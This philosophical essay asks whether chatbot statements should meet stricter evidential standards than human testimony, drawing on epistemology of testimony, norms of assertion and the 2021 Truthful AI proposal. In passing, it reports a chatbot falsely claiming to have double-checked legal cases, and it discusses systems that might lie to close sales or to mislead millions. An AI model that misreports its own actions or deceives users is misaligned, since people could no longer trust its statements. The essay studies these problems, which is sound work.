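# Whether machine assertions should meet higher evidential standards than human testimony

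## Testimony, assertion and the standards applied to them

In philosophy, testimony means telling someone that something is so, in or out of court, in a way that can give the hearer a reason to believe it. People learn most of what they know about history and science, and even their own date of birth, through testimony. Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about when it is reasonable to believe what one is told, and more recently about what a speaker needs before stating something as fact. Both debates developed around human speakers. People now ask chatbots many of the questions they used to ask a colleague or a librarian, which raises the question of whether a machine should have to show more evidence than a person who says the same thing. A standard is asymmetric if it requires more of the machine for the same claim in the same setting.

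In a stock example of testimony, found in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, a traveller in a new country asks a stranger for directions, and the stranger answers that the hotel is three blocks down the road. The traveller knows almost nothing about the stranger's honesty or sense of direction, but believes the answer without asking for a map. Most people think this is fine and even call the result knowledge. Robin K. Hill, in Communications of the ACM, gives the example of someone who claims to know the way to a restaurant thanks to "that guy on the corner". Gelfert (2018) observes in *Testimony* that philosophers mostly agree that testimony is an important source of knowledge. They argue about how and when it works.

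### What the hearer needs

David Hume argued in *Of Miracles* that people trust witnesses only because they have repeatedly found that reports match the facts. If experience had not shown that people have tolerable memories, some inclination to truth and a sense of shame when caught lying, nobody would have any reason to trust them. Hume therefore thought a hearer should trust witnesses less when they are few, contradict each other, stand to gain, hesitate or insist too strongly. He also thought that the more unusual the reported fact, the stronger the testimony has to be, and that an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost "reasoned justly".

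Thomas Reid drew the opposite conclusion from Hume. In a chapter of 1764 that appears in *The Philosophy of Reid*, he proposed two inborn principles. The principle of veracity is a propensity to speak the truth, which even great liars follow most of the time. The principle of credulity is a disposition to believe what others say. Reid argued that if trust came from reasoning and experience, infants would have the least of it and worldly adults the most, when in fact the reverse is true. He added that if hearers started out neutral, most could not find reasons for believing "the thousandth part" of what they are told. Reid accepted that adults learn from experience whom to suspect, but he thought hearers should trust a speaker unless they have reason for doubt, partly because speakers tend to tell the truth. His case for trusting a speaker who lacked that tendency would be much weaker.

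The modern descendants of these positions are reductionism and non-reductionism. A reductionist holds that a hearer needs positive reasons to believe a speaker, beyond being told. The name comes from the idea that trust in testimony reduces to perception, memory and inference. A non-reductionist holds that a hearer may believe what she is told unless she has reason to doubt it.

C. A. J. Coady, whose 1992 book *Testimony* did much to revive the subject, is a non-reductionist. Diller (2010), in *Refining Reid's Principle of Credulity*, quotes his remark that "Jones told me" can be as good an answer to "How do you know?" as "I saw it". Coady objects that nobody could carry out the Humean programme. To confirm that people generally tell the truth, a hearer would have to check Alice's word against Bill's and Bill's against Carly's, which is circular, or personally verify large amounts of medicine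 and history. He also argued that a public language is possible only if testimony is reliable. Roughly, if people's reports bore no relation to the facts, nobody could learn what the words meant. Metanexus' *The Epistemology of Testimony* treats this argument as central to Coady's book. Even if it works, it supports trust in reports at large and gives a hearer very little information about a particular stranger. Coady's reading of Hume is also open to dispute, and *Against Coady on Hume on Testimony* defends Hume against the charge that he requires each person to confirm reports by their own observation alone.

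Elizabeth Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, concedes that checking testimony as a whole is hopeless, but argues that a hearer needs evidence only about the particular speaker and statement. To be trustworthy, the speaker must be sincere and competent, where competence means that if she sincerely said this, it would be true. The hearer should always monitor for both, though mostly unconsciously. On her view, the hearer can assume sincerity unless there are signs of duplicity, but can assume competence only on matters people nearly always get right, such as their own name, what they had for breakfast, or what is in front of them. On anything harder, the hearer needs specific knowledge of the speaker's abilities and circumstances, so even a human stranger's competence on tax law or drug doses can't be assumed.

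Monitoring speakers may not help hearers much. Michaelian (2010), in *In defence of gullibility*, reviewed the psychology of lie detection and concluded that hearers who monitor speakers are about as reliable as hearers who trust blindly. This counts against Fricker's claim that a liar's manner usually gives him away. It counts less against the demand that hearers know about the speaker's competence, because they learn about that from background facts rather than from the speaker's manner.

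In *On Testimony*, an interview with Richard Marshall, Jennifer Lackey argues that for testimony to justify a belief, the statement must be reliable and the hearer must have some positive reason to accept it, though a weaker one than reductionists want. She gives a case for each condition. In the first, a hearer has excellent reasons to trust a friend who vouches for a bird expert. The expert is in fact incompetent and happens to be right about albatrosses through wishful thinking. The hearer's belief isn't justified, because the expert's statement was unreliable. In the second, a walker picks up a diary dropped by an alien, apparently written in English, which reports that tigers have eaten some of the aliens. The report is true and reliable, but the walker has no idea whether aliens lie, whether the words mean what they seem to, or whether a "diary" is a kind of novel, and so ought to suspend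 judgement. Perrine (2014), in *In defense of non-reductionism in the epistemology of testimony*, argues that Lackey's counterexample to non-reductionism fails.

### How much a report should move belief

Some reductionists answer the charge that hearers lack good reasons by working out the probabilities. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a claim is true once a speaker has made it:

P(true | said) = p·h / (p·h + (1−p)·f)

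The prior, p, is the probability of the claim before anyone said it, h is the chance that the speaker would say it if it were true, and f is the chance that the speaker would say it if it were false. The numerator covers true reports and the denominator covers all reports.

Suppose a man at a harbour has h = 0.9 and f = 0.05. He says that the last ferry leaves at nine, which the traveller already thought 70% likely. The true reports come to 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 and the false ones to 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015, so the claim is now about 98% likely. He also says that the ferry is free tonight, which the traveller had thought 1% likely. The true reports come to 0.009 and the false ones to 0.0495, so this claim is only about 15% likely, even though the man is just as reliable as before. For it to be more likely true than false, f would have to fall below 1%, or somebody else would have to back him up. A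 second, independent witness of the same quality would raise the 15% to about 77%. Asking the same man again would help much less, and probably not at all.

Hume's maxim about miracles follows fairly directly from this. Hume said that testimony establishes a miracle only if the testimony's falsehood "would be more miraculous" than the event. On one natural reading, that means (1−p)·f must be smaller than p·h, which is the condition for the claim to be more likely true than false.

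f is the chance of this particular false statement, which can differ a lot from the speaker's overall error rate. The odds against any given lottery number winning are millions to one, yet readers rightly believe a newspaper that prints last night's winning number, because a misprint could have produced any of millions of other numbers. By contrast, hearing a popular misconception again is weak evidence for it, because many speakers would repeat it even though it is false.

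The formula has no term for what kind of thing the speaker is. If a person and a machine have the same h and f for a claim, a hearer should believe them equally. If the machine's f is higher, she should believe it less, but she is still applying the same standard to both. *Norms of Credibility* (2018) quotes and then challenges the philosopher Miranda Fricker's general rule that a hearer must match the credibility she gives a speaker to the evidence that he is offering the truth. Applying a different standard to machines requires a further reason. Possible reasons are that hearers cannot estimate a machine's f, or that one machine repeats the same mistake to a million people.

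### What the speaker needs

An assertion is a statement put forward as true, and the speaker can be criticized if it is false or unfounded. A norm of assertion is a rule about when a speaker may make one. The best-known proposal is Timothy Williamson's, that a speaker should assert something only if they know it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* sets out the evidence, which comes mostly from how people talk. "How do you know?" is nearly always a fair reply to an assertion, even though the speaker never mentioned knowing. A speaker who falls back on "well, I think so" has retreated from the assertion. "Dogs bark, but I don't know that they do" sounds absurd, even though it could be true. Many people also find it wrong to tell someone flatly, before the draw, that her lottery ticket will lose, however long the odds. If that intuition is sound, a very high probability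 is not always enough for a flat statement.

The main objection to the knowledge norm is that it is too strict. Knowledge requires truth, so a careful speaker with strong evidence breaks the norm if her claim turns out to be false. Williamson's defenders reply that she has a good excuse for breaking it. Jonathan Kvanvig would instead require justified belief, which a speaker can have and still be wrong. Lackey requires only that the claim be reasonable for the speaker to believe, whether or not she believes it. Her example is a creationist schoolteacher who rejects evolution but, having read up on it, tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. Lackey thinks that the teacher asserts properly and that the children learn something from her that she doesn't know herself. Some proposals are stricter than the knowledge norm, such as Jason Stanley's, which requires certainty.

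Sanford Goldberg holds that the standard for assertion varies with what the parties can take for granted about each other's interests and need for information. Knowledge may be the usual standard, but reasonable belief may be enough in a philosophy seminar, and something nearer certainty may be necessary elsewhere. This is one way to develop the common view that higher stakes demand more evidence. A waiter who half remembers the recipe can tell a diner who dislikes nuts that the cake has none, but if the diner has a nut allergy, the waiter should ask the kitchen. Some philosophers hold that the stakes affect whether someone knows something, a view called pragmatic encroachment. On this view, the waiter's half-memory counts as knowledge when the diner merely dislikes nuts but not when the diner is allergic.

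High stakes raise the evidential standard for reassurance but may well lower it for warnings. Kvanvig notes in *Norms of Assertion* that all sides accept that a speaker may break the norm of assertion when someone's life depends on it. For example, a passer-by who merely suspects that the ice is thin should shout that it won't hold.

The claim that there is a single norm of assertion is also an assumption. Keith DeRose called it "little more than an item of faith" on Williamson's part, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Assertion*.

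### How a language model produces a factual sentence

Philosophers disagree about whether a machine can assert anything, but how a language model produces a sentence is clear enough. The model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one). Its developers set billions of internal numbers, called weights, by training it to predict a huge body of text, then adjust them by rewarding answers that human raters or automatic checks score highly. When someone asks what year the Eiffel Tower opened, the software picks a likely next token, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. It produces "1889" because that year appears near the tower's name in many training documents, and training left a trace of the pattern in the weights. It does not look up where the fact came from. If the training text contained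 little about a subject, the same procedure can produce an equally fluent sentence with the wrong year. With retrieval, the software first searches the web or a set of documents and adds passages from the results to the model's input. The model still generates its answer token by token, but the passages make some continuations much more likely. The system then has a source to cite, though the model can still garble the passage or draw on its weights instead.

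### Five things a "higher standard" can mean

People who call for machines to meet a higher evidential standard can have quite different demands in mind. Take the claim that the last ferry leaves at nine. A stricter rule might require any of these:

a) Better grounds before speaking. The speaker has to check today's timetable instead of relying on last summer's. The hearer may never notice the difference.

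b) Sources shown to the hearer. The speaker has to produce the timetable or say where it hangs. This is a sourcing obligation, and it is separate from having good grounds: a harbourmaster may know the times by heart and show nothing, while somebody else waves a timetable for the wrong island.

c) A label of origin. The hearer has to learn who or what produced the sentence, which leaves open whether the ferry really goes at nine.

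d) A test for admission. A judge or an editor decides whether the statement gets in front of its audience at all.

e) Liability for error. The speaker pays if the hearer misses the boat. Nobody checks anything in advance, though the prospect of paying probably makes the speaker more careful.

Different items on this list also apply to different human speakers. The man at the harbour owes decent grounds and, if someone asks how he knows, some sort of answer, but rarely a source. A journalist often owes a source, and may owe it to an editor even while keeping the name from readers. Scholars owe their readers references that anyone can follow up. An expert witness typically has to disclose the basis of an opinion and may have to satisfy a judge about the method before a jury hears it, whereas an ordinary eyewitness mostly needs to have been present. A doctor owes the patient good grounds and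 faces a negligence claim for lacking them, but rarely gives a citation.

People's assertions are held to different standards in different settings, so whether a rule for machines is stricter depends on which human standard it is compared with. A chatbot that gives a ferry time without a source is doing what a person at the harbour would do, so a rule against it would hold the chatbot to a higher standard. But journals already require human authors to cite sources in a literature review, so requiring a chatbot to do so would hold it to the same standard.

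## Whether a chatbot's answer counts as testimony

In 2020 Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller argued that computers can assert things, using a pair of cases like these. An airport employee announces over a loudspeaker that the flight to Oslo leaves from gate 22. A week later, a computer takes the gate number from the flight database, composes the same sentence and plays it over the same loudspeaker in a synthetic voice. Freiman and Miller argued that the message does the same job in both cases, strikes travellers the same way and gives them knowledge for the same reason. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (Almotahari 2025) quotes their argument in order to reject it.

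Whether the computer asserts seems to matter a good deal. If it does, the norms of assertion apply to it as they do to the employee, and there is no obvious reason to hold it to a higher standard. If it doesn't, a non-reductionist's permission to believe what one is told may not cover its output, because that permission applies to telling. Philosophers also disagree about how widely machine assertion is accepted. Almotahari thinks many authors accept it, while Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, think few do.

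### Who stands behind the announcement

One natural answer is that the airport is making the announcement through the computer, which philosophers call proxy assertion. Williams and Bayne trace the idea to Philip Nickel, whose example is a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to the shop for flour. She does the talking, but he is responsible for what she says. The airport is in a similar position, because it chose the system and accepts in advance whatever the system announces, and passengers who miss the flight will complain to the airport. On this account, the computer's announcement has to meet the same standard as the employee's, because the airport is the speaker in both cases.

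Now suppose the traveller asks a general-purpose chatbot on her phone, and it produces the same sentence. Williams and Bayne point out that nobody in particular is speaking through it, and no one at the company that built it has thought about the Oslo flight. They also borrow a dilemma from Butlin and Viebahn's *AI assertion* (2025). A proxy who reads out a script is only a channel, and a chatbot does more than that. A proxy with some freedom over the words, such as a spokesman, makes his own assertions about what his employer thinks, so he must already be capable of assertion. Proxy assertion therefore can't explain the chatbot's answer as it does the loudspeaker announcement.

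Butlin and Viebahn hold that a speaker asserts only if its outputs have the function of describing how things are and the people it deals with can sanction it. A language model trained only on raw text fails the first requirement. Further training that rewards correct or well-grounded answers may give a model's outputs a descriptive function, but Butlin and Viebahn hold that such a model still fails the second requirement, and so does not assert. As Williams and Bayne explain it, sanction requires that listeners keep track of the speaker's credibility, that the speaker be sensitive to this, and that losing credibility be bad for the speaker. Listeners do notice which chatbots get things right, and human ratings shape a model during training, but losing credibility is not bad for a chatbot. Butlin and Viebahn compare it to a thermometer with a button that people press when the reading is wrong.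 After enough presses the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself, but it seems odd to say that anyone has punished it.

An employee who sends 180 people to the wrong gate will be embarrassed and may be reprimanded, and knowing this helps keep her careful. Hume counted the shame of being caught lying among the reasons we trust witnesses at all. Someone who can't rely on a speaker's shame needs another reason to expect the truth, but it need not be a better one. Developers retrain or withdraw inaccurate systems, which may improve accuracy as much as embarrassment does.

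Williams and Bayne think that chatbots' answers fall between assertion and non-assertion, in a category they call proto-assertion. They compare chatbots to a toddler who answers "zoo!" when someone asks what she did today. The toddler has some of what assertion requires, in a faltering form, and they think the same is true of chatbots. As evidence that models have something like beliefs, they cite an experiment in which Marks and Tegmark found directions in the internal activity of two LLaMA models that track whether an input sentence is true. Shifting the activity along those directions made the models treat false statements as true, and true ones as false. A parent who believes "zoo!" relies on what she already knows about the day. If chatbots are in a similar position to the toddler, hearers should probably rely on background knowledge more than they would with an adult.

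### The testimony gap

Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that a machine can't testify because it can't be responsible for what it says. They follow the philosopher Robert Brandom, for whom an assertion is a commitment to defend the claim with reasons and to accept what follows from it. Brandom's example is a two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire but doesn't grab a favourite toy and run, because the child hasn't grasped what the words mean. Most people who have considered the question agree that a machine can't be morally responsible for what it does. Sparrow and Flenady conclude that it can't take on this kind of commitment either, and that its output is "evidentially worthless" unless a human being vouches for it.

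They think people overlook the gap because somebody has nearly always vouched for the machine already. A traveller who believes she is trusting a loudspeaker is really trusting the airport. To vouch properly, a person needs the right qualifications, a record of sound judgement among peers and, usually, some way to tell whether the machine is working. That person doesn't need a full explanation of how it works, and long observation of its reliability may be enough. Whoever vouches also stays responsible afterwards. If a duty manager announces the gate shown on the computer and the plane leaves from gate 31 instead, "the computer said so" may excuse her but doesn't justify what she told people.

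"Evidentially worthless" is too strong, as an example that Sparrow and Flenady take from Brandom shows. A trained parrot reliably squawks "That is red!" in front of red things. The parrot describes nothing, but anyone who knows about the correlation can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby. Similarly, a passenger who has flown from this airport every week for a year, and has always found her plane at the announced gate, has good evidence even if nobody vouches for the announcement. Her evidence is just as good even if, as Sparrow and Flenady would say, she is then responsible for the inference. The remaining difference from testimony is that somebody must have checked that the output is reliable.

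### What people owe a chatbot

Almotahari argues that present-day language models can't assert, using "assertion" narrowly for the way people pass on knowledge when a conversation goes as it should. On this account, asserting requires the ability to transmit knowledge as successful assertions do, which requires the ability to cooperate. A cooperative speaker has "discursive respect", a disposition to give the other person's conversational goal its proper weight and to act accordingly. Almotahari holds that the models can't have this disposition and so can't speak cooperatively.

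Almotahari defends the premise that models lack discursive respect indirectly. In a joint activity, a person who takes your goals seriously can expect the same from you. Someone who asks a lost stranger at a station whether he needs help, hears "yes", and walks off explaining that she was only curious has wronged him, whereas someone who closes a browser tab while a chatbot is halfway through a reply has wronged nobody. Almotahari infers that people don't owe chatbots discursive respect, and therefore that chatbots don't have it for people, since people would otherwise owe it in return.

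The last inference is open to doubt. Almotahari accepts that an adult can have discursive respect for a very young child who owes nothing in return, because the adult has taken on something like a caretaker's role. Perhaps a chatbot that helps a lost passenger has a similar role, and that is why she owes it nothing. Almotahari would presumably reply that talk with small children isn't cooperative conversation in the full sense. That saves the argument, but it also means that fewer human utterances count as assertions. The airport example has the same effect, because Almotahari contrasts the employee with the computer only on the assumption that her announcement isn't "a robotic performance of a mindless task". An employee who reads forty gate changes an hour off a screen may well not meet that condition, but no traveller would ask her for more evidence for that reason.

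### Make-believe that informs

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, asks how people can learn from chatbots when the main theories of meaning seem to imply that their outputs are meaningless. On these theories, words have meaning because a speaker intends something by them, because she follows a convention that she could have broken, or because the right causal chain connects her words to things. Chatbots seem to meet none of these conditions. Mallory's solution is that users play a game of make-believe in which the chatbot is a character who talks. Some games of make-believe are meant to convey facts. A teacher who says that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot invites the class to imagine Italy as a boot, and the class learns where Crotone is. Similarly, the user of a pocket calculator "asks" for a sum and reads the marks on the screen as numerals, although the calculator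 doesn't understand numerals.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, agree that the outputs lack literal meaning, because literal meaning requires intentions that the models can't plausibly have. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, think the problem is with the theories of meaning, which philosophers built around human beings and should loosen to cover machines. Williams and Bayne have a different objection to Mallory's account, which treats a chatbot as differing from a calculator only in being a more convincing prop. They think a chatbot is closer than a calculator to being a speaker, in substance as well as appearance.

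This makes very little difference to the passenger. Even a philosopher who thinks the loudspeaker announcement is strictly meaningless will still walk to gate 22. For Mallory, whether to trust a system depends on facts about that system, such as its design, its training data and whether outsiders can probe it.

### Reading the loudspeaker as an instrument

Most of those who deny that machines testify compare them to instruments. Brandom says his parrot is at most a measuring instrument. Almotahari suggests that language models may be like reliable clocks, or like animals that signal to each other. He borrows Edward Craig's distinction between an informant, who tells people things, and an indicator, from which people can learn things. Mallory quotes Ernest Sosa, who defines a reliable instrument as one that would tend to answer people's questions correctly.

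People trust a thermometer because someone has checked its readings against known values in the conditions where they will use it, not because they think it is sincere. Suppose the airport's engineers test the computer in the same way, checking 300 of its announcements against the gates the planes actually used, and find no mistakes. If the true error rate were e, the chance of finding no mistakes would be (1 − e)^300, which is about 5% when e is 1%. So the engineers can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1%. To be as confident that it is below 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 announcements without a mistake. Both figures assume that the checked announcements are representative of later ones. Announcements from a quiet week in July would be a poor guide to the error rate during a January snowstorm, when many gates change.

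A fair sample is much harder to get for a general-purpose chatbot. Magnus argues in *On trusting chatbots* that a single truth rate makes no sense for chatbots, because their accuracy depends on the topic, the wording of the question and the earlier conversation, and because developers keep changing the models. This is a good objection to rating a chatbot's overall accuracy with one number, but a weaker objection to testing it for a narrow job, such as reading out gate changes from one database.

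### Five ways of sizing up a source

Hearers rarely have test results for a source, so they judge it in other ways. Magnus discusses five of these and argues that each has problems when applied to chatbots. The examples come from ChatGPT in 2023, and some are now out of date.

People trust some sources because of their standing. Magnus thinks a chatbot can't have standing because it models only what people write, not the world they write about, and so is indifferent to truth. A language model trained on everything people say about chess might play decently for a while, then make an illegal move or produce an anecdote about Bobby Fischer. Magnus grants that a model trained only on records of the board game Othello forms an internal representation of the board, but expects the other text in a chatbot's training data to interfere with such a representation. Magnus also cites a lawyer who asked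 ChatGPT whether the cases it had supplied were real. It replied that it had double-checked them in legal databases, which it had no way of doing. This is the most dated part of the argument, because chatbots with retrieval now do look things up, and the LLaMA experiment is some evidence that models represent more about truth than Magnus allows. A machine can also get standing from whoever deploys it, which is why passengers believe airport loudspeaker announcements.

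Style is another clue. Someone who writes like a physicist has usually spent time among physicists and learned some physics from them. A language model picks up the style whether or not it gets the physics right, so the clue loses most of its value.

A reader can also ask whether the claim itself is plausible. Magnus allows that this still works for rejecting nonsense. ChatGPT once credited the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis to William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, and even a reader who doesn't know the thesis can see that two of the names don't match. Checking plausibility works less well for deciding whether to accept a claim that sounds right. People generally signal whether they are guessing or reporting, but according to Magnus, a chatbot's wording can be timid or confident regardless of the claim. Developers can measure that mismatch and train chatbots to reduce it, so it looks more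 like a fault in particular chatbots than in chatbots generally.

A reader can also spot-check a source by asking about things she already knows and, if the answers are right, trusting it on the rest. (Magnus calls this calibration, which more often means the match between stated confidence and the rate of being right.) It would be a strange coincidence if a human expert's knowledge ran out exactly where the questioner's did. ChatGPT, however, could give a pretty good answer about inductive risk, a much-discussed topic in the philosophy of science, and then several paragraphs of often terrible answers about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, a related idea that only a handful of papers call by that name. When Magnus asked about the thesis without first asking about inductive risk, ChatGPT replied that it had no information.

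Finally, a reader can compare several sources. Magnus thinks that asking several chatbots is little better than asking one, presumably for the same reason that asking the man at the harbour twice adds little. If she also consults traditional sources, it isn't clear why she needed the chatbot. Most people who want a quick answer won't compare sources.

This supports one possible reason for an asymmetric standard, though Magnus doesn't claim it proves chatbots untrustworthy. The reason is that hearers can't estimate how often a machine would produce a given sentence if it were false. Showing a source would help, because a passenger whose phone displays a link to the airport's departures page can judge the page by its reputation instead of having to judge the chatbot.

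### When the computer says sorry

In *The Inconsistency Critique*, Petruzella (2025) argues that people need a principled reason for treating AI systems as informants on some subjects but not others. On history or law, people argue with a system's answers, accept corrections and cite the results. When a system describes its own experience, they dismiss the description as a pattern from the training data, even though its answers about history are patterns from that data too. People also tend to accept a system's denials that it has feelings while explaining away its affirmations, although training shapes both. Petruzella takes no position on whether AI systems have inner states, and objects only to ruling out the subject in advance.

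One possible reason is that factual answers can be traced back to evidence through the historians and scientists whose work is in the training text. Human descriptions of feelings give a model the vocabulary but no access to feelings of its own. Petruzella replies that human reports of pain can't be traced to external evidence in that way either, and that people trust AI systems on facts mainly because they can check the answers. A defender of this reasoning can add that humans share a biology and so probably share an inner life. Petruzella grants that this has some force, but asks which biological features matter and what would count as their equivalent in a machine.

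It seems reasonable to treat the two kinds of sentence differently because one is easier to check. The airport can count how often the gate given is wrong, but nobody can yet count how often a system produces "I find this interesting" when it is false. That justifies suspending judgement about the sentence, but not dismissing it. The reason concerns the claim rather than the speaker, so the employee who has to apologize forty times a day gets little more credit for her regret than the computer does.

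### Moore's paradox

The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that a sentence like "The flight to Oslo leaves from gate 22, but I don't believe it does" may well be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert it. The usual explanation is that people who assert something represent themselves as believing it. The absurdity disappears if an employee is only reading the first half from a script she thinks is wrong, and then adds the second half as her own comment.

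In *Assertion and Belief* (October 2026), Zheng, Cao and colleagues tested whether language models pick up on this. They gave each of 200 simple statements three endings: Moore's, a harmless one ("but that's okay") and a contradiction ("but it isn't"). They then asked twelve models whether a speaker called Robin made sense. With few exceptions, the models ranked the sentences as people do, with Moore's version between the harmless one and the contradiction. Rewording Moore's version mostly didn't help. But when Robin read the first half aloud from a worksheet, acceptance rose by 53 percentage points if the models reasoned step by step before answering and by 40 if they didn't, compared with 6 and 15 points for the harmless sentence.

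To find out where these judgements came from, the researchers then had each model rate what Robin would say in each of twelve situations and, separately, which situation she was probably in given what she had said. If the judgements came from reasoning about the speaker, the two sets of ratings should agree, but mostly they didn't. Most models' ratings of what Robin would say fitted the rule that people assert what they believe, even against their evidence, a rule broken by Lackey's creationist teacher, who tells her class about evolution. But depending on the model family, models with reasoning on also accepted Moore's sentence in 27% to 58% of the situations in which, by their own ratings, Robin would never say it. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their reasoning texts. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox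 as a fact about sentences rather than as a requirement on speakers.

The models were judging someone else's words, so the experiment can't show whether they make assertions themselves. It bears mainly on theories that require a speaker to understand the norms of assertion. The models have part of that understanding, which fits the idea of proto-assertion better than a simple yes or no about whether they assert. It would help to know how well people's ratings agree with one another on the same test.

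### Stricter, different or neither

A passenger who wants to catch a plane may think none of this matters. If the computer's announcements are right as often as the employee's, and she has equally good grounds for thinking so, it is hard to see what else she could need. Almotahari largely accepts this reply, allowing that a reliable signal can transmit knowledge without any respect behind it, though not by assertion. Sparrow and Flenady also allow that a record of reliability can justify relying on a machine. So even people who deny that machines testify think hearers can learn from them, and the denial can't by itself show that machine assertions should meet a higher evidential standard.

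A hearer needs some evidence that a report is reliable, as well as the reliability itself. Lackey's walker with the alien diary had a reliable report but no reason to believe it. Classifying the computer's announcement as testimony matters here only for non-reductionists, who allow the passenger to believe the employee without such evidence. If the computer isn't telling anybody anything, that permission doesn't cover its announcement, and the passenger needs positive reasons to believe it. This standard is asymmetric but mild, since anyone who has spent time in airports has plenty of reasons to believe the loudspeaker. Reductionists require positive reasons for both announcements. Elizabeth Fricker wants hearers to monitor sincerity and competence, and competence matters just as much when the speaker is a machine, though sincerity mostly ceases to apply.

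Denying that a chatbot's answer is testimony supports a different kind of standard, validation. This is stricter than the human standard in one way, since the airport tests the computer against known gates before passengers hear it and doesn't usually do that with an employee. It is more lenient in another way, since passengers can fairly ask the employee "How do you know?" but nobody expects an instrument such as a thermometer to give its sources. The claim that chatbots are instruments therefore doesn't support requiring them to show their sources. The better argument for that requirement, which comes from Magnus's survey, is that nobody can test a chatbot in advance on every question people will ask it, and readers have few other ways to judge the answer. That argument applies almost as well to an anonymous poster on a web forum, and it weakens as a machine's job gets narrower and its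 record gets longer.

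## The 2021 proposal to hold AI to stricter standards of truth

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, made the fullest early case for holding AI to a stricter standard of truth than people. They wanted rules against AI falsehoods that would cover many statements people can legally make, and that would get stricter as the technology improved. GPT-3, a leading language model at the time, was wrong often enough that most people knew not to trust it. Evans and colleagues worried more about its successors, which might pick whichever sentence was most likely to close a sale, whether or not it was true.

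In one example from the 2021 proposal, a health insurer's AI system wrongly tells a customer that her policy doesn't cover an expensive, effective treatment. A clerk could make the same mistake. Laws against false statements often apply only if the speaker meant to deceive or the statement did harm. Under the proposal, the AI system's statement could break the rules even if nobody meant to deceive the customer and she got the treatment anyway.

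### Truthful, honest and negligent

Evans and colleagues call a system truthful if it states only what is true, and honest if it states only what it believes. A system whose beliefs are all true is "undeluded". An honest and undeluded system is therefore truthful. If the insurer's chatbot believes last year's policy terms still apply and repeats them, it is honest but untruthful. A system that has no beliefs and never says anything passes all three tests, so developers also have to consider how often a system gives a true answer when asked.

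Nobody can build a perfectly truthful system, so Evans and colleagues propose a rule against negligent falsehoods, which are statements that an AI system could feasibly have recognized as unacceptably likely to be false.

Evaluators judge the likelihood of falsehood using everything known, including facts that came out later. The acceptable risk depends on the setting and on how confident the statement sounds. A claim that is 60% likely to be true might be acceptable with "probably" in front of it but not without. Feasibility depends on what the system could easily have found out and on what AI can do at the time. If the insurer never gave the chatbot the new policy terms, the insurer is at fault.

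Evaluators would compare the chatbot with other AI systems in the same position, because judging it by its own abilities would reward companies for deploying weak systems. Alternatively, the evaluators and a set of benchmark systems could each give the statement an accuracy score from 0 to 1, and the statement would be negligent if both scores fell below a threshold. If the threshold is 0.3 and the evaluators give the chatbot's statement 0.05, the statement is negligent if the benchmark systems give it 0.1. If they give it 0.8, because the policy's wording would mislead any current system, the statement is false but not negligent. The standard rises as the benchmark systems improve.

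In one respect the proposed standard is more lenient than the knowledge norm for human speakers, which forbids asserting a guess even when it is right. A chatbot that guesses right meets the standard because it hasn't stated a falsehood, and it doesn't have to show the customer the policy document.

### Why the test looks only at what was said

A rule against lying would require evaluators to find out what a system believes. Evans and colleagues thought this was too hard to do for systems in general, and a developer who wanted to deceive people could build a system too opaque to assess. If training rewarded a system both for being honest and for stating something false, the system could satisfy both demands by coming to believe the falsehood. Evans and colleagues would still use honesty tests as a supplement. Experiments like the one that found directions for truth inside the LLaMA models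 may eventually make such tests more useful.

To test for harm, evaluators would have to trace what the customer did after the conversation and what would have happened otherwise, whereas checking the policy's wording might take ten minutes. They would also miss people who were deceived and never found out.

Critics reply that ignoring harm makes it difficult to set penalties. Suppose a company is fined $10,000 for every clear falsehood. An insurer would still profit from a false denial that saves it $80,000, while a small shop whose chatbot gets a hat size wrong may have to close. Evans and colleagues would let the standard vary between industries. This would help the shop, but it wouldn't solve the problem within a single insurer, whose false statements can range from trivial to very profitable.

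### Two reasons to ask more of machines

Evans and colleagues first argue that the pressures that discourage people from lying don't transfer well to machines. They use the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's list of four: law, social norms, the market and physical reality. Many laws against falsehood require an intention to deceive, and it is unclear what a chatbot intends. A court could pursue an insurer that deployed the chatbot, but the insurer didn't choose its words. Social disapproval doesn't bother a chatbot, and the people who deployed it may be unknown or may plausibly say the falsehood was an accident. The market makes it hard to hire people to lie, because they might become whistleblowers. An insurer that wanted to mislead 10,000 customers would once have needed many discreet clerks, but now it needs software. Physical reality works much as before, since people still don't believe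 what they can easily see is false.

This argument supports replacing the lost pressure, which isn't quite the same as demanding more of a chatbot than of a clerk. Much of the gap would close if the insurer had to answer for its chatbot exactly as it does for its staff. The argument is stronger when nobody can tell who deployed the system.

The other reason is that high standards should eventually be easier to meet and enforce for machines than for people, with fewer drawbacks. A clerk held to this standard would have to give up white lies, jokes without a warning and any confident remark that experts think is probably wrong. Scientists and lawyers who speak in court come close to it after long training, but still make mistakes. A developer may be able to build a chatbot that can't lie even when its owner tells it to. Examiners can question a chatbot before release and record everything it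 says afterwards, while doing the same to a clerk would require constant surveillance. People also have an interest in keeping the freedom to lie, to protect privacy and free speech, and Evans and colleagues doubt that machines will have a comparable interest any time soon.

The claimed savings on testing and recording are fairly convincing. The claim that machines could consistently meet the standard was a forecast, and Evans and colleagues admitted that nobody yet knew how to build such systems. Low cost alone also doesn't justify the standard. It has to bring some benefit, and they think the main one is trust. A customer who can't tell a chatbot's true statements from its false ones has to believe both or doubt both, so every falsehood makes the true statements less useful.

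### One mistake and a thousand listeners

Evans and colleagues also point out that one system could tell personalized lies to millions of people. Scale matters even when nobody is lying.

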